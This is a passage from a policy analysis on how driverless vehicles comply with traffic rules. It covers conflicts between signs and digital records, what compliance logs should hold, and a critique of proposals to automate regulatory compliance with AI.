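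The British division of roles would help most with the outdated copy, because a regulator could ask whether the entity failed to supply the update or the operator failed to act on it. It would help less with a wrong record, because the council that published it is neither the entity nor the operator. The scheme is largely untested, as the government aims to implement it fully only in the second half of 2027.

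### When the sign and the record differ

At ramp R, the order itself settles most disagreements between sign and record, because the closure applies only while the signs are up.

In Britain, the legal order, the sign and the digital record can disagree. DfT's *TRO-Modelling Key Concepts*, a guide to the data format for digital traffic orders, treats the order, the road features it creates and the signs as separate things to model. The order creates the restriction, but drivers usually need signs as well. For example, on a road without the usual street lighting, a court can't convict a driver of breaking a local speed limit unless signs show the limit.

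The digital record is only an extract of the order, so it ranks below both. Under the Department for Transport's user guidance, councils aren't expected to use the digital service to create orders or publish them for the first time, so a council can't lower a speed limit just by editing the record.

Suppose a council orders the speed limit on an unlit country road cut from 60 mph to 40, and the record shows 40 before anyone has put up the signs. A human driver at 50 can't be convicted of breaking the new limit, while a robot that follows the record will drive at 40, which is legal under either limit. If the signs show 40 and an old record still shows 60, the robot should also drive at 40.

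Following the stricter source works well for speed limits but not for every rule. If a street is signed as one-way northbound but recorded as one-way southbound, the stricter reading forbids both directions. The car should take another street and send a discrepancy report.

Old paper orders make such conflicts likely. Engineers working with British councils described ageing records and inconsistent systems to Highways Magazine. These orders often define a restriction, such as a stretch of double yellow lines, by measurements from fixed points. A clerk who digitises the order correctly may therefore produce a record that differs from the paint on the road.

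California law also favours the physical sign. Its Vehicle Code presumes that a traffic sign in roughly the right form was lawfully placed, unless someone proves otherwise. No similar presumption seems to exist for a work-zone feed. Emergency geofencing is the main exception, because the official's message imposes a duty on the company even if there is no sign on the street. A green light at the edge of the area doesn't cancel that duty, since it allows the car to proceed but doesn't require it to enter.

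### What a log must hold

A good log would show which of the four mistakes put the car on ramp R. It would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Example at ramp R | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Rule record and version | Order 417, version 2, with the agency's signature | Whether the agency's record was wrong |
| Formal rule and software version | The exact formula the car ran | Whether the translation was wrong |
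| Last refresh | 22:30, from the agency's server | Whether the copy was outdated |
| Facts, with sources and times | Front camera, 22:40:55: no sign detected | Whether the car misread the scene |
| Confidence | 60% that no sign was present | Whether the fact should have been "unknown" |
| Result and action | "Allowed"; the car took the ramp | Whether the car followed the checker |
| Human override | None, or the worker's name, time and reason | Whether a person made the decision |

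The log of an override should also include the images the remote worker saw, because approving the ramp from a blurred picture is a different mistake from ignoring a clear sign.

California's minimum is much narrower. The California DMV requires a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must preserve that data for three years. If the car enters ramp R without hitting anything, this requirement doesn't apply. Even after a crash, 30 seconds may be too short, because a car going 60 mph that chose the ramp from a mile away did so a minute before reaching it.

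The DMV can request more than the recorder holds, including the version of the driving software. The DMV's published lists don't mention the version of the rule record or the time of its last refresh. The lists aren't exhaustive, so the DMV could ask for both, but a company can't supply data it never kept. The state should name both entries, because they take very little storage and could settle a dispute that hours of video would not.

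### Could AI make compliance cheap?

Better logs and more careful checks cost money. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argued in January that AI itself could reduce such costs. They were mainly concerned with laws on AI development, but they think the argument also matters in other fields. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Complying with regulation can be expensive. One estimate they cite is that an average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.
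2. Much of the work happens on computers, such as following changes in the law, turning requirements into company procedures, and writing reports.
3. AI agents will be able to do a growing share of this work, possibly faster, more reliably and more cheaply than people.
4. If the rules stay the same, compliance should therefore cost less.
5. Lawmakers can use this to reduce the conflict between safety and innovation, for example by delaying a law until AI can largely automate compliance with it.

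O'Keefe and Frazier call the mechanism in the last step an "automatability trigger". In their example, a law on exporting AI models would take effect only after an official found a tool that could tell which models it covered. The tool would have to cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation and have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each. They acknowledge that waiting is risky because dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools do.

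#### Testing the argument on robots

The first premise clearly holds for driverless vehicles. The second holds only in part, because many of the costs are physical. California requires hundreds of thousands of test miles on public roads for heavy trucks, and a faster copilot doesn't reduce that requirement. SB 1246 defines remote assistants and local incident technicians as natural persons, so a company can't replace them with software unless the legislature changes the law.

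O'Keefe and Frazier allow for this. Their definition of an AI agent covers only computer-based tasks, and they exclude physical work, tasks that need human input and rules that impose a waiting period. These exclusions leave most of the argument intact for AI developers, but they cover a large part of a robotaxi company's compliance costs. If reading and translating rules made up 20% of those costs (an invented figure), doing that work for free would still leave 80%.

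The third premise is plausible for legal text, but no one can tell from a perfect formula for ramp R whether the signs are up. AI can help establish such facts, for example by comparing camera images from many cars, but reading more documents won't be enough.

The fourth premise still holds in a weaker form, since compliance should become somewhat cheaper. The trigger in the fifth step is harder to apply here. A 1% false-negative rate may be acceptable when a person can review the result before anyone exports a model. But if a fleet passed 100 freeway closures a night and its checker missed 1% of them, a car would enter a closed lane about once a night. Waymo lost its freeway permission after 11 reported incidents in 40 days.

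O'Keefe and Frazier's idea of automating the regulator's side could help more. They suggest that a company's AI could ask a regulator's AI questions and get almost immediate guidance. For example, a trucking company could ask whether "direct route" means the shortest or the fastest path. The answer would be of little use unless the DMV agreed to stand by it, so the DMV would have to decide what its rule means.

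### A company's own checker as evidence

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding firms that properly use approved compliance software. Regulators might inspect these firms less often or presume that they complied unless the evidence shows otherwise. In the strongest version, using the software would be conclusive proof of reasonable care and would block negligence claims.

There is quite a good case for giving some reward to companies that pay for a careful checker and keep full logs. They give investigators better evidence than companies that keep few records, and they shouldn't be worse off for having recorded their own mistakes. O'Keefe and Frazier point to a partial precedent in the EU's AI Act, which lets companies rely on approved codes of practice to show that they comply.

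They also attach conditions. The firm must not give the software incomplete or misleading information, the software should resist manipulation, and the regulator must be confident that it works in practice. Ideally, several suppliers would compete to provide it.

The checker approved the car's plan in all four ramp R cases. If a checker has a veto and works as designed, every action the car takes has its approval, including any unlawful ones, so its approval can't show that a disputed action was lawful. A presumption of compliance would help the company most when the checker was wrong, and the injured road worker would have to find the error in software that the company controls.

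The company also chooses many of the checker's settings. It could treat a missed sign as no sign, and its logs would show fewer violations than those of a more honest competitor. An approval scheme could forbid that setting, but a regulator would need to test the whole system on real closures to find others with the same effect.

A presumption is more reasonable for duties that software can check from complete documents, such as filing a quarterly report on time. For driving, a court or regulator should accept the log as evidence of what information the car's software had and what it did, and should consider it when judging how careful the company was. Suppose the log shows that the agency's signed record gave 23:00 and that the car refreshed the record ten minutes before reaching ramp R. This evidence is a good reason to be lenient with the company, but the officer was still right to issue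 the notice.
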